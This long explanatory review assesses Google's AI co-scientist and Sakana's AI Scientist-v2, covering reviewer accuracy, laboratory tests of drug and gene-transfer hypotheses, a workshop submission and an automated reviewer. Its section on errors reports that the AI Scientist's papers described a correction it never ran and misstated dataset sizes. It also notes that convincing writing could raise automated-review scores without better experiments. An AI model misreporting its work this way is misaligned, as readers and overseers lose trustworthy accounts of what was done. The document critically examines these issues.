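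Search also raised the average correctness score of these ideas, all known to be right, from 7.4 to 8.46. The increase alone is hard to interpret, because a reviewer who scored all ideas higher, right or wrong, would produce the same result.

Other tests used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The questions have an answer key, so the result does not depend on a language model's grading. Refinement by the Evolution agent raised precision on GPQA from 70.9 to 75.4 percent. It also raised the average quality score of research hypotheses from 4.7 to 5.6, but the system graded those itself. The GPQA result is therefore better evidence that refinement can correct mistakes, at least on questions with known answers.

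Gottweis and colleagues compared the Ranking agent's debate prompt with a plain request to pick the better hypothesis. With the debate prompt, the agent ranked high-quality hypotheses more accurately and was less affected by the order in which they appeared.

### How well the reviews separate right from wrong

Several ablations report an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for a reviewer who scores at random and 1 for a perfect reviewer.

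On GPQA, web search raised the AUC of the Reflection agent's reviews from 0.643 to 0.651, and in a separate test the Meta-review critique raised it from 0.629 to 0.634. The critique had a larger effect on a dataset the team had constructed, raising the AUC from 0.521 to 0.597. All these values are much closer to chance (0.5) than to a perfect score (1).

The effect of such values on selection depends on how many candidates are correct. Suppose that each of 100 hypotheses has a 10 percent chance of being correct, and that the scores of correct and incorrect hypotheses follow two normal distributions of equal width. The table shows how often the highest-scoring hypothesis would be correct.

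| AUC | Corresponding reviewer | Top-scoring hypothesis is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Random scores | 10% |
| 0.521 | Constructed dataset, without the critique | 12% |
| 0.597 | Constructed dataset, with the critique | 20% |
| 0.651 | GPQA, with web search | 29% |
| 0.90 | A much better reviewer, for comparison | 87% |

A reviewer with an AUC of 0.65 would nearly triple the success rate, which could save a laboratory a lot of work, but the top hypothesis would still be wrong about 70% of the time.

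These figures may understate what the whole system can do because they describe single reviews, while the tournament averages out some of the random error over many comparisons. The GPQA test of web search also ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small and fast model, and a stronger one might judge better. But a hypothesis at the edge of what is known may be harder to judge than a multiple-choice question, because it has no settled answer and the literature offers less help.

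### Can the system's own judge be trusted?

Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the Elo rating is automatic and does not rest on independent ground truth. Among their reasons for taking it seriously is that the system does not optimise it directly. This is true in that nobody trains the model to raise the rating, but there is still indirect pressure to raise it, because the Evolution agent picks its starting material by rating and the critique draws on the same debates that determine the ratings.

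They also had four language models rank the outputs for the 15 goals, and all four preferred the co-scientist's. Two of the four came from OpenAI, so any bias of Gemini models toward Gemini's writing can't fully explain the result. But the four models may share other biases, such as one toward long, detailed answers.

The human experts barely preferred the co-scientist to ordinary models, so the apparent agreement between their preferences and the Elo ratings adds very little support for the ratings.

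In a better check, reported in the February 2025 preprint, the team had the system answer GPQA questions and compared the Elo ratings of its answers with the answer key. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct. Because the key is independent of the judge, this is evidence that the tournament can detect correctness. It does not show how strong the relation is for open research questions, and the modest AUCs on GPQA are a reason for caution.

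The rating is therefore a reasonable guide to which hypotheses a scientist should read first, but poor evidence that any of them is true or that a longer run has produced more true ones. Gottweis and colleagues call for more objective measures than the current ranking.

### Results, next steps and final choices

The system does not automatically receive experimental results. Gottweis and colleagues mention a connection to automated laboratories, which would supply them, only as a possibility for the distant future. They also list learning from experimental feedback as a future improvement. By itself, the co-scientist searches by generating and ranking hypotheses, with an unusually elaborate procedure for criticizing and revising them.

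A scientist can make the co-scientist part of an adaptive process by entering a result and running it again. None of these evaluations tested whether the next proposals would be better, or would even differ in a sensible way.

There is little sign that the system plans experiments several steps ahead. The matches compare hypotheses on novelty, correctness and testability, and none of these criteria measures whether a hypothesis would make later experiments possible. The final overview offers a roadmap of research areas with experiments for each, which a scientist could use to plan a series. The published applications needed little such planning, however. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) described the hypotheses as largely straightforward, such as that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. A laboratory can begin to test such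 a hypothesis by adding the drug to cells.

People make the final selection. Google DeepMind says the system can explore thousands of research directions, and the scientist reads only the proposals near the top of the list. In the study of drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, an expert clinician wrote the goal in less than an hour, and the final review and choice of candidates for the laboratory took about three hours.

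## What happened to the co-scientist's hypotheses in the laboratory

Researchers compared the co-scientist's hypotheses with experiments in three areas: drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, drugs for liver fibrosis, and the spread of genes between species of bacteria. For leukaemia and fibrosis, laboratories tested the proposals on human cells. For the bacteria, a laboratory had already done the experiments but not published them, and its researchers wanted to see whether the system would reach the same explanation. Gottweis and colleagues write that expert scientists guided the system and set the priorities for laboratory work in all three areas.

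### Leukaemia: from 2,300 drugs to five

Drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs, can save time because doctors already know much about the drugs' safety. The team limited the system to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which gives 78,200 possible pairs. After oncologists reviewed the predictions favourably, the team began laboratory tests for one of the cancers, acute myeloid leukaemia (AML).

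Expert oncologists received the 30 top-ranked drug hypotheses for AML and chose five to test. They favoured drugs that act on several disease pathways, and drugs whose mechanism earlier laboratory work had linked to AML.

Three of the five drugs, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, inhibited leukaemia cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not. The usual measure of potency is the IC50, the concentration at which a drug has half its maximum inhibiting effect. A lower IC50 means the cells are more sensitive. Binimetinib's IC50 was as low as 2 nanomolar (nM) in the leukaemia cell lines, apart from one called NOMO-1. The IC50 was much higher in TK6, a line of non-leukaemic blood cells used as the control. That difference matters because a compound that harms all cells equally is of little use as a medicine.

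Binimetinib, an approved treatment for melanoma, had already been tested in AML. A phase II trial, an early test of whether a drug helps patients, had found limited benefit in patients who had mutations in RAS genes and had already been through many treatments. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge the trial but point out that the co-scientist proposed a different use, as part of a patient's first treatment and without genetic testing. The idea was that binimetinib might change how well untreated leukaemia responds to chemotherapy. The cell experiments did not test this, since they measured the effect of binimetinib alone.

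The team later gave the system a set of clinical variables, including laboratory activity and safety data, and asked it to analyse how the drugs might be used in patients. It suggested binimetinib for frail, heavily pretreated patients, because the body breaks the drug down by a route that avoids severe interactions with common antifungal medicines. The safety reasoning is sensible, but the trial had found little benefit in heavily pretreated patients. This analysis was the closest the leukaemia work came to returning laboratory results to the system, and the system did not propose a new experiment in response.

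Cerivastatin lacks the good safety record that makes drug repurposing attractive. Its maker withdrew it from sale in 2001 after deaths from muscle breakdown.

### Three "novel" candidates and KIRA6

For a harder test, the team asked for a ranked list of drugs that nobody had tried to repurpose for AML and that had no supporting preclinical evidence. This time the system received no expert feedback and no scores from DepMap, a database of the genes that cancer cell lines need to survive, so the results for the first five drugs did not shape the new list. Domain experts again reviewed the list and chose nanvuranlat, KIRA6 and leflunomide for testing, although Gottweis and colleagues describe this as a test of what the system could propose without oversight.

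Only KIRA6 had a clear effect. It blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with a build-up of misfolded proteins. The table compares its potency in four leukaemia lines and the control.

| Cell line | Type | IC50 of KIRA6 | Sensitivity compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 nM | 18 times as sensitive |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 nM | 1.25 times as sensitive |
| TK6 | Control | 180 nM | – |
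| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 nM | About one-fifth as sensitive |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 nM | About one-tenth as sensitive |

Two of the four leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the control, and NOMO-1 was barely more sensitive, so the case for KIRA6 depends on KG-1a. The geometric mean of the four leukaemia values is about 216 nM, slightly worse than the control's 180 nM.

Gottweis and colleagues suggest that blocking IRE1α may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells, which KG-1a resembles. This may be right, but it is based on four cell lines, only one of which responded strongly. Testing several other primitive lines and more than one kind of healthy cell could support or refute it. The experiments also don't show that KIRA6 works by blocking IRE1α. To check that, a laboratory could remove the IRE1α gene from KG-1a cells and see whether the drug still inhibits them.

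The two failures are also less clear than they look. The paper reports that nanvuranlat and leflunomide had limited effect on MOLM-13 cells. KIRA6 was least effective in that same cell line, and might have counted as a failure too if it had been judged on that line alone.

The system's own review rated the KIRA6 hypothesis as moderately novel. It found that researchers had already explored IRE1α as a target in AML, though not with this compound. A figure caption in the *Nature* paper calls KIRA6 "completely novel", but the system's rating is more accurate. KIRA6 is a laboratory compound that no regulator has approved for any disease, so proposing it for AML isn't repurposing in the usual sense.

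### Seven drug combinations

The team also asked the co-scientist for drug combinations that would work better than the drugs alone, and tested seven of them in MOLM-13 and KG-1a cells. In MOLM-13, the effects were mostly synergistic, meaning larger than the drugs' separate effects would predict. In KG-1a, the same combinations showed a mix of synergy and antagonism, in which drugs weaken each other.

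Whether a drug combination counts as synergistic depends on the effect expected from the drugs together. If one drug inhibits 40 percent of cells, another inhibits 50 percent, and they act independently, the second drug inhibits half of the 60 percent that the first one spares, for a total of 70 percent. Under the Bliss independence rule, only an effect above that total is synergistic. Under the highest-single-agent rule, the combination only has to do better than the best drug alone, so any effect above 50 percent is synergistic. A combination that inhibits 60 percent of cells is therefore synergistic by the second rule but antagonistic by the first. The team applied both rules to a combination of three drugs, and used another standard measure, the combination index, for a pair.

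Gottweis and colleagues conclude that the system could find good combinations without large-scale screening. Supporting this conclusion requires knowing how often other plausible combinations of cancer drugs are synergistic in MOLM-13 cells. If most are, choosing seven good ones takes little skill.

### Liver fibrosis and a comparison with a human expert

Liver fibrosis is scarring caused by long-term injury, in which cells called myofibroblasts fill the liver with collagen and other proteins. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, tested drugs on organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human stem cells. They had engineered the stem cells so that cells making collagen would glow. They made the organoids fibrotic by adding TGFβ, a signalling protein that promotes scarring. A successful drug reduces the glow, and a dye for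 cell nuclei shows whether the drug is also killing cells.

The researchers chose the general area by asking the co-scientist for testable hypotheses about epigenomic changes (changes in how cells package and mark their DNA) in fibrosis. The system suggested three targets. Gary Peltz, the Stanford geneticist whose laboratory ran the tests, chose two others from the literature for comparison.

| Target | Proposed by | Drugs tested | Effect on fibrosis |
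|---|---|---|---|
| HDACs, enzymes that make DNA packaging more compact | Co-scientist | Vorinostat | Blocked, without toxicity |
| BRD4, a protein that helps cells read genes | Co-scientist | JQ1, I-BET762, ZEN-3694 | Blocked by all three, without toxicity |
| DNMT1, an enzyme that adds chemical marks to DNA | Co-scientist | GSK3685032 | None, and toxic to cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | GSK126 | None |
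| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | PFI-3 | None |

Two of the system's three targets worked and neither of Peltz's two did. This favours the system, but with only five targets, chance alone would put both successes among the system's three 30 percent of the time.

Peltz had chosen EZH2 because drugs that block it had reduced fibrosis in two mouse models. The target's failure in the organoids may mean that the mouse results don't carry over to people, or that the organoids lack something important, such as immune cells. Only tests in patients could settle which choice of target was better.

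Accounts also differ on how the system's three targets were chosen. A Google DeepMind post about the study (2026) says that Peltz asked the system to propose three candidates. Gottweis and colleagues write that experts selected three top-ranked hypotheses, and *AI co-scientist*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that they chose from the top 15. If experts did choose, the comparison is between an expert working alone and experts choosing from the system's list. That comparison is still useful because laboratories would use the system this way, but it is weaker evidence of the system's own judgement.

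The published study covers 25 drugs, up from 14 in the May preprint by Guan, Inchai and colleagues (2025). Vorinostat compared well with drugs already known to prevent fibrosis in these organoids. TGFβ changed the DNA packaging around 636 genes. Vorinostat reduced the number of these changes by 91 percent, compared with 94 percent for a drug that blocks the signalling protein p38 and 43 percent for a BRD4 inhibitor. A drug that blocks the TGFβ receptor prevented all of these changes.

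The researchers added the drugs at the same time as TGFβ, so these experiments show that the drugs can prevent scarring, but not that they can reverse it, which is what a patient with existing fibrosis would need.

The idea of using vorinostat was not entirely new either. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had previously considered it as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but they also cite limited earlier evidence. In cell cultures it had suppressed the activation of hepatic stellate cells, which can turn into myofibroblasts, and in rodents it had reduced liver injury and fibrosis. A careful literature search could therefore have found the connection, although the test in human organoids added new evidence. The unedited preview of the *Nature* paper by Gottweis and colleagues contained the phrase "three novel epigenetic modifiers". The final version drops "novel" from that phrase but still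 describes the targets as novel elsewhere.

The system also recommended ways to study how the drugs work, including sequencing the RNA of individual cells and mapping which stretches of DNA are open. Guan and colleagues used both of these standard methods. The recommendations are a plan for a single study. According to PsyPost's *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, the researchers used one prompt and its response for the paper. The system therefore had no chance to revise its ideas after the DNMT1 drug failed.

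### What a hit rate shows without a comparison

A sample of five is too small to estimate the success rate precisely, as the wide 95 percent confidence intervals show. Still, three successes out of five is high for drug discovery, where most candidates fail.

| Test | Successes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, first five drugs | 3 of 5 | 15–95% |
| Leukaemia, "novel" drugs | 1 of 3 | 1–91% |
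| Fibrosis, co-scientist's targets | 2 of 3 | 9–99% |
| Fibrosis, Peltz's targets | 0 of 2 | 0–84% |

A larger sample would narrow these ranges but would not show how much the system contributed, because that depends on how often comparable drugs succeed without it. If 10 percent of the drugs an oncologist would consider plausible for AML inhibit leukaemia cells in a dish, five of the plausible drugs picked at random would produce three or more successes less than 1 percent of the time. If 50 percent inhibit the cells, the same result would occur half the time. The leukaemia study cannot distinguish between these cases because it did not also test drugs chosen in another way.

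The true figure may be fairly high, because cancer drugs are designed to stop cells from growing and many other compounds also do so at high enough concentrations. The oncologists also preferred drugs with earlier evidence in AML, so some of the credit for the three successes belongs to them and to that evidence.

A fairer trial would test three sets of drugs from the same list of 2,300: some from the top of the system's ranking, some picked by oncologists who hadn't seen the ranking, and some picked at random. The people running the tests would not know which set each drug came from. Adding a few drugs from the bottom of the ranking would show whether the ranking predicts how well the drugs perform in the tests.

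The results so far show that the system's list contained drugs worth testing. Gottweis and colleagues call the validation preliminary and say that success in cell lines does not guarantee success in animals or patients.

### An unpublished answer about bacterial genes

The third case concerns phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a capsid, or head, that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. Phage-inducible chromosomal islands (PICIs) are stretches of DNA in bacterial chromosomes that use phages to travel between cells, and they can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. One group, the capsid-forming PICIs (cf-PICIs), makes its own heads but uses phage tails. A given tail attaches only to certain bacteria, so researchers did not understand how cf-PICIs had spread to so many species.

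José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their teams at Imperial College London found that cf-PICIs take tails from phages of unrelated species, and that the resulting hybrid particles can deliver DNA to new hosts. He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) published the finding in *Cell*.

Penadés had put the question to the co-scientist in 2024, before the team published its answer. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the co-scientist returned five possible explanations within two days, ranked by priority. The top one matched the team's main finding, that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages and so widen their range of hosts. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, present this comparison as a way to test an AI system without waiting years for someone to check its hypothesis.

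Early coverage, such as Slashdot's *AI Cracks Superbug Problem In Two Days That Took Scientists Years*, stressed that the hypothesis was unique to the team and that nobody there had shared it, quoting a BBC report. But *New Scientist*'s *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* pointed out that the team had published a 2023 paper on how these elements steal phage tails and had given it to the system. When they wrote that paper, the researchers thought that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell.

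In *New Scientist*, Penadés agreed that "everything was already published, but in different bits," and said the system had put them together.

Older papers also contained some parts of the hypothesis. *Pirating conserved phage mechanisms promotes promiscuous staphylococcal pathogenicity island transfer* (2017) argued that related islands cross between species by exploiting phage mechanisms, and reported nearly identical islands in two species of staphylococcus. *Hijacking the Hijackers* (2019) described frequent transfer of PICIs even between genera, the grouping above species.

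The remaining step, from stealing tails in one cell to using the tails of many different phages, was therefore fairly short. The *New Scientist* article suggests that the system may have succeeded because it missed the supposed limitation that had held the humans back. Missing such limitations could still be useful, since experts do get stuck on wrong assumptions. But a system that ignores limitations will also propose many things that real limitations rule out, and we can't tell from a single success how often that happens.

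### What recovering a known result can show

The full answer was unpublished, so the language model could not have memorised it from a paper. This is an advantage over testing a system on old discoveries. According to the *New Scientist* article, other AI systems the team tried did not find the answer. If those systems received the same material, the answer was not obvious from it.

The test is limited, however, because its designers already knew the answer, which can affect how they phrase a question and which papers they attach. According to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, the team built the question around a topic it had studied for more than ten years and its own recent experiments. Asking how tail-stealing elements reach new species already points towards tails. People who know the answer may also be generous when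 judging whether a broadly worded hypothesis matches it.

A better test would use dozens of unpublished findings from different laboratories. People who didn't know the answers would write the questions, and independent judges would score the responses. Running the system with and without the 2023 paper would show how much of its success in this case came from that paper.

The test also provides little evidence of how much time the system saves. Buntz (2025), in *Google AI ‘co-scientist’ can reduce early hypothesis generation from weeks to days*, repeats Google's comparison of the system's two days with the team's ten years of research. But those ten years included the experiments that established the answer and much of the work that made the question possible. The system started with the question and some of that research, and it ran no experiments. After two days, a laboratory would have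 had five explanations to test, with the correct one ranked first, which might have saved a good deal of time, though nobody knows how much.

The other four explanations may be more informative. In *Sparks of original thought*, an online discussion of the case, a participant quotes Penadés as saying that all four made sense, and that his team had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. The researchers don't already know whether that explanation is right, so their result will test a prediction.

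### Follow-up work in 2026

Other laboratories have since used the system on new problems. In a May 2026 post, Google DeepMind described work by Filippo Menolascina, a bioengineer at the University of Edinburgh, on the liver disease MASH (metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis). His team asked why the drug resmetirom helps only some eligible patients. The co-scientist proposed that the NLRP3 inflammasome, a group of proteins that triggers inflammation, links inflammation and metabolism in the disease. The post says that experiments later verified the hypothesis, but it gives no data, cites no paper and doesn't mention how many other hypotheses the system produced.

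*4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* (Meares, 2026), published on Google's blog in June, describes four research projects. Such examples show that scientists find the system worth using, but Google has little reason to include failures on its own blog. Tests by an outside laboratory would be more informative, for example of KIRA6 on a wider range of leukaemia and healthy cells, or of vorinostat on organoids that are already scarred.

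## The AI Scientist-v2, April 2025: tree search over experiments and a paper that passed workshop review

Like Sakana's first system, The AI Scientist-v2 writes and runs its own experiments, so results come back within hours and nobody has to enter them. It needs no human-written template and uses a tree search, which repeatedly extends the most promising of its attempts so far. Sakana AI's post *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (March 2025) announced that one of the system's papers had passed review at a workshop. Yamada and colleagues published the preprint describing the system in April, and Lu and colleagues described both versions in *Nature* in March 2026.

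### Stages and nodes

A run starts from a description of a topic, such as a workshop's call for papers. A language model proposes an idea, searches for related work and revises the proposal. The finished idea is a file containing a hypothesis, an abstract, a list of experiments and the likely risks. A program called the experiment manager then takes the idea through four stages:

1. Write a simple program that works. The stage ends when one runs without errors.
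2. Tune settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a network.
3. Run the experiments that test the idea, until the computing budget for the stage is used up.
4. Run ablations, again until the budget is used up.

Accounts differ on when the second stage ends. In the preprint and the main *Nature* text, it ends once training has settled and the code has run on at least two datasets. In the supplement, it ends when the code beats a baseline on measures that a language model chose.

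Every attempt is a node in a tree. A node holds the experiment plan, the code, any error message, the running time, the measured results, the plots, and comments from language models on the code and plots. In the preprint, the first stage has up to 21 nodes and each of the others up to 12, for a maximum of 57 attempts of up to an hour each.

To create a node, a language model writes a plan and code, and the system runs the code immediately. If the code crashes, the system marks the node as buggy and stores the error. If the code works, the system plots the results and passes the plots to a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text. This model looks for problems such as missing legends, unclear labels or misleading charts. If it finds one, the system also marks the node as buggy.

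In each round, the system picks several nodes and extends them in parallel. With a preset probability it picks a buggy node to repair, and otherwise it picks a working node to improve. GPT-4o chooses among the working nodes based on their results, training curves and plots.

At the end of a stage, a language model selects the best node, which becomes the root of the next stage's tree. The system drops the other branches. It also repeats the selected experiment with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run, and reports the mean and standard deviation. The repeats can expose a result that came from a lucky run, but they don't correct for faulty test data, which every repeat uses.

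### A small tree worked by hand

This example uses the idea behind the accepted workshop paper, but the numbers are invented. A neural network learns to evaluate arithmetic expressions such as 3+4. The hypothesis is that penalising large changes between neighbouring steps in the network will help it evaluate combinations it has not seen. The system extends two nodes of the search tree at a time.

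| Stage | Node | Built on | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | First draft | Crashes |
| 1 | B | – | Another first draft | Runs, but the plot has no legend |
| 1 | A1 | A | Repairs the crash | 60% correct |
| 1 | B1 | B | Adds the legend | 52% correct |
| 2 | A2 | A1 | Raises the learning rate | 48% correct |
| 2 | A3 | A1 | Trains for longer, on two datasets | 84% correct |
| 3 | A4 | A3 | Adds a penalty of strength 0.1 | 83% correct |
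| 3 | A5 | A3 | Adds a penalty of strength 1 | 71% correct |
| 3 | A6 | A4 | Weakens the penalty to 0.01 | 84% correct |
| 4 | A7 | A6 | Uses a simpler network | 80% correct |

Both first drafts are buggy, so the system repairs them. A1 does better than B1 and becomes the root of the second stage, where A3 scores highest. The third stage adds the penalty. A strong penalty makes the results worse, so the system abandons A5 and extends A4 with a weaker penalty. Suppose that three repeats of A3 score 82, 85 and 85 percent, and three repeats of A6 score 81, 84 and 87. Both average 84 percent, so there is no sign that the penalty helps.

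The system plans experiments adaptively, based on earlier results. If A5 had scored 90 percent, the system would probably have extended it and tried even stronger penalties. The tree also lets the system return to A4 after a failure like A5, which Sakana's first system could not do.

### What a result can change

Lu and colleagues give an example in which the system studied how to stop a network from relying on shortcuts, such as recognising a digit by its colour instead of its shape. In the first node, the system built a set of handwritten digits in which colour and digit were linked. In later nodes, it fixed a crash, rebalanced the data because some combinations of colour and digit were missing, added two sets of photographs and switched to a network already trained on other images. The ablations varied, among other things, how strongly the method was applied. Throughout, the system changed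 how it tested its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis the same.

Lu and colleagues explain that the idea file carries the hypothesis, task and measures of success into the experiments to keep the study from drifting from the proposal. If the hypothesis fails, the system can report that, but it has no stage for replacing the question with a better one.

The accepted paper was such a report. Its idea file was titled "Enhancing Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks via Compositional Regularization", but the paper's title referred to "Unexpected Obstacles". So results can reverse the expected conclusion. However, the system's writing instructions also specified that the workshop wanted negative results, which made the change easy.

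Studies did depart from their original plans, and not always because of what the system had learned. The accepted paper's idea file proposed tests on two standard benchmarks and on translation, but the paper reported only arithmetic. For a study of pest detection in crops, the system tried to train one network on several datasets and use a method for adapting it to new kinds of images. That code failed, so the system used a version that trained a separate network on each dataset. Yamada and colleagues think it would probably have chosen the fuller version if the code had run. Discarding programs that crash favours questions that are easy to program, even when a harder one would be more informative.

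The system does little look-ahead. It tunes the baseline before testing the idea, which makes the later comparison fairer, but the designers fixed that order for every study. Within a stage, the system usually extends the working node that currently looks best, so it is likely to drop an approach that needs two unpromising steps before it works. The only visible effect of the budget is that the manager suggests making third-stage experiments more complex if they finish much faster than the time allowed.

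### Forty ideas and three submissions

The workshop, called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, invites papers on negative and unexpected results. It was part of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The workshop's organisers and the conference leadership agreed to the trial beforehand, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved it. The team and the organisers agreed to submit only three papers to avoid overburdening reviewers. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones, and could opt out of reviewing AI-generated papers.

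The system generated about 20 ideas on the workshop's theme. The researchers then changed the instructions to ask for applications in areas such as agriculture and public health, and got about 20 more. They chose three of these roughly 40 ideas, ran the full system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. The preprint does not give the number of runs, so it is hard to tell how much the selection helped.

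Yamada and colleagues compare their selection of manuscripts to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes review, not how often it does so. That is a reasonable first question, but because they chose which manuscripts to submit, the system's success rate across all its manuscripts is probably lower than one in three.

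The *Nature* paper lists correct code and correct formatting among the selection criteria. Yet one submission, on how wrong labels in training data affect a model's confidence, had question marks in place of citations, and a reviewer called it a late draft. The other manuscripts for that idea were presumably worse if this one was the best.

The paper on the penalty received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, averaging 6.33, which put it in about the top 45 percent of submissions. The other two papers fell short of acceptance. The team withdrew the successful paper, as agreed in advance, because researchers have no settled rules for publishing machine-written work. The organisers therefore never made a final decision on it, though Lu and colleagues report that the workshop would very likely have accepted it.

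The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions. If three papers each have a 70 percent chance, at least one is accepted 97 percent of the time, and at most one 22 percent of the time. One acceptance out of three is therefore compatible with papers of ordinary workshop quality or somewhat worse. It does show that a paper written entirely by a machine can satisfy three reviewers who know that some submissions are machine-written.

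### The announcements beside the numbers

The word "publication" in the title of Sakana's 2025 post is wrong, since the team withdrew the paper before it was published. In the post itself, Sakana is more careful, explaining that "passing" means an average score above the usual acceptance threshold and that the organisers could still have rejected the paper. The *Nature* abstract claims only that a manuscript passed the first round of review, and gives the acceptance rate.

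In its 2026 announcement of the *Nature* paper, Sakana AI wrote that the manuscript scored higher than 55 percent of human-authored papers, which places it in roughly the top 45 percent. The researchers had also hand-picked the other two submissions, but if acceptance followed the scores, those were in about the bottom 30 percent.

The 2025 post also said that people only supplied a broad topic and picked three papers. It left out the change of instructions between the two batches of ideas, which only the preprint reports. The team also downloaded the dataset for the pest study by hand, because the system could not fetch it, and cut it to a tenth of its size. People did not edit the code, results or text of the submitted papers, so the claim that the system wrote them is justified.

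### Errors in the three papers

The researchers reviewed all three papers and their code, and published their findings. They rated the accepted paper 5 out of 10 by workshop standards and 4 by main conference standards, and concluded that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

The most serious error in the accepted paper is overlap between its training and test data. According to the paper, the 200 test expressions did not appear in training, but when Yamada and colleagues regenerated the data ten times, an average of about 57 percent of the test set overlapped with the training set.

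The true overlap between the training and test sets was probably close to 100 percent. The published function picks two numbers from 1 to 9 and an operator, so addition and multiplication give only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible expressions. The chance that 1,000 random training examples miss a particular expression is (161/162)^1000, or about 0.2 percent. A test set of 200 random draws contains about 115 different expressions, or 57 percent of 200, so the check seems to have counted each repeated test question only once.

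If so, almost every test question also appeared in the training data, so the experiment could not show whether the penalty helps with new combinations. It is therefore not evidence for the paper's negative result, which may still be true.

The code also differed from the paper's formula. The formula penalises changes in the network's hidden state, its running memory of the expression, while the code penalises differences between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol before the network processes it. That pushes neighbouring symbols such as 3 and + towards the same representation, which could make them harder to tell apart. The reviewers asked why the penalty should help, but they could not tell from the paper that the code applied it to embeddings.

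Another error was visible in the paper itself, where the text described two types of network as performing about equally but the chart showed one far ahead, with 100 percent accuracy. When the researchers repeated that experiment with numbers from 10 to 19, the better network's accuracy fell to 56 percent and the other's fell from 85 percent to zero.

The rejected papers had similar faults. The paper on wrong labels reported that temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident models, helped slightly, but the system had written code for this correction and never used it. The researchers suspect that the writing stage treated the plans and code as evidence that the experiment had been run. The pest paper reported 25,126 images, but the experiments used about 2,500.

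Finding such errors requires reading the code and rerunning parts of it. In the summary of their workshop talk, Yamada and colleagues acknowledged that checking the system's output takes a lot of time. Any estimate of how much work the system saves should account for that time.

### The automated reviewer

Lu and colleagues wanted to compare hundreds of papers, too many for human reviewers to grade, so they used an automated reviewer based on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model writes five separate reviews of each manuscript using the NeurIPS review form. It then weighs the reviews, as a conference's area chair would, and decides whether to accept the paper.

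The researchers compared the automated reviewer's decisions with ICLR's real ones. Their human benchmark was a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects, so a reviewer that accepts everything scores 50 percent.

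| | Human committees | Automated reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Ordinary accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Accepted papers that it rejects | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| Rejected papers that it accepts | 17% | 45% | 52% |

The last column is a check for contamination. The model may have seen decisions on older papers during training, but it can't have seen those from 2025. Balanced accuracy fell by three percentage points, which is within the margins of error, so memorised decisions can't explain much of the performance.

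Sakana AI concluded that the reviewer "matches human performance". Its balanced accuracy does, but it makes very different errors. Human committees reject many papers that another committee would accept, while the automated reviewer accepts about half of the papers that the conference rejected. The company also cited a higher F1 score, which combines how many accepted papers a reviewer finds with how often its acceptances are right. The automated reviewer scored 0.62 on the older papers, and the human committees scored 0.49. But about 35 percent of those older papers were accepted, so accepting all of them would score 0.52. The two conferences also had different submissions, and Lu and colleagues note that the comparison is inexact.

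Leniency matters most when good papers are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 machine-written manuscripts deserve acceptance. At the 2025 error rates, the reviewer would accept about 8 of those 10 and 47 of the other 90. Only about 15 percent of the accepted papers would deserve acceptance, compared with 10 percent of all the manuscripts.

### Newer models and more computation

Lu and colleagues used this reviewer to score papers that the AI Scientist wrote with models released over about two years, from GPT-4 to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5. Papers from newer models scored higher on average. Release date accounted for about half of the variation (R² = 0.517), and the trend is very unlikely to be due to chance. The reviewer scored the average paper from the latest models close to the borderline for acceptance at a workshop.

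Sakana AI called this a "scaling law", but three to six papers per model are too few to establish the regularity that name implies. The chart also combines papers from the template-based system and the newer, template-free one. If the newest models were mostly used with the newer system, some of the improvement may come from the system.

In another test, the researchers varied the number of nodes in the tree, up to about 30, and scored 30 papers at each setting. Average scores rose with more nodes, but by less than one point on a ten-point scale, and they stayed at around 4 or below. This is evidence that more attempts produce somewhat better-looking papers, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning from earlier results and how much from having more attempts to choose from. To separate the two, one could give the system the same number of nodes but have it write every program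 without seeing the results of the others, then pick the best.

An automated score can be useful for comparing large groups of papers because it costs little to produce, applies the same standard to every paper, and has some relation to what conferences accept. The averages in these tests also avoid the exaggeration that comes from reporting only the top-scoring paper. But the automated reviewer reads the manuscript and not the code, so it could not detect that test questions had appeared in training or that a reported correction had never been applied. A newer model that writes more convincingly could therefore earn higher scores without doing better experiments.

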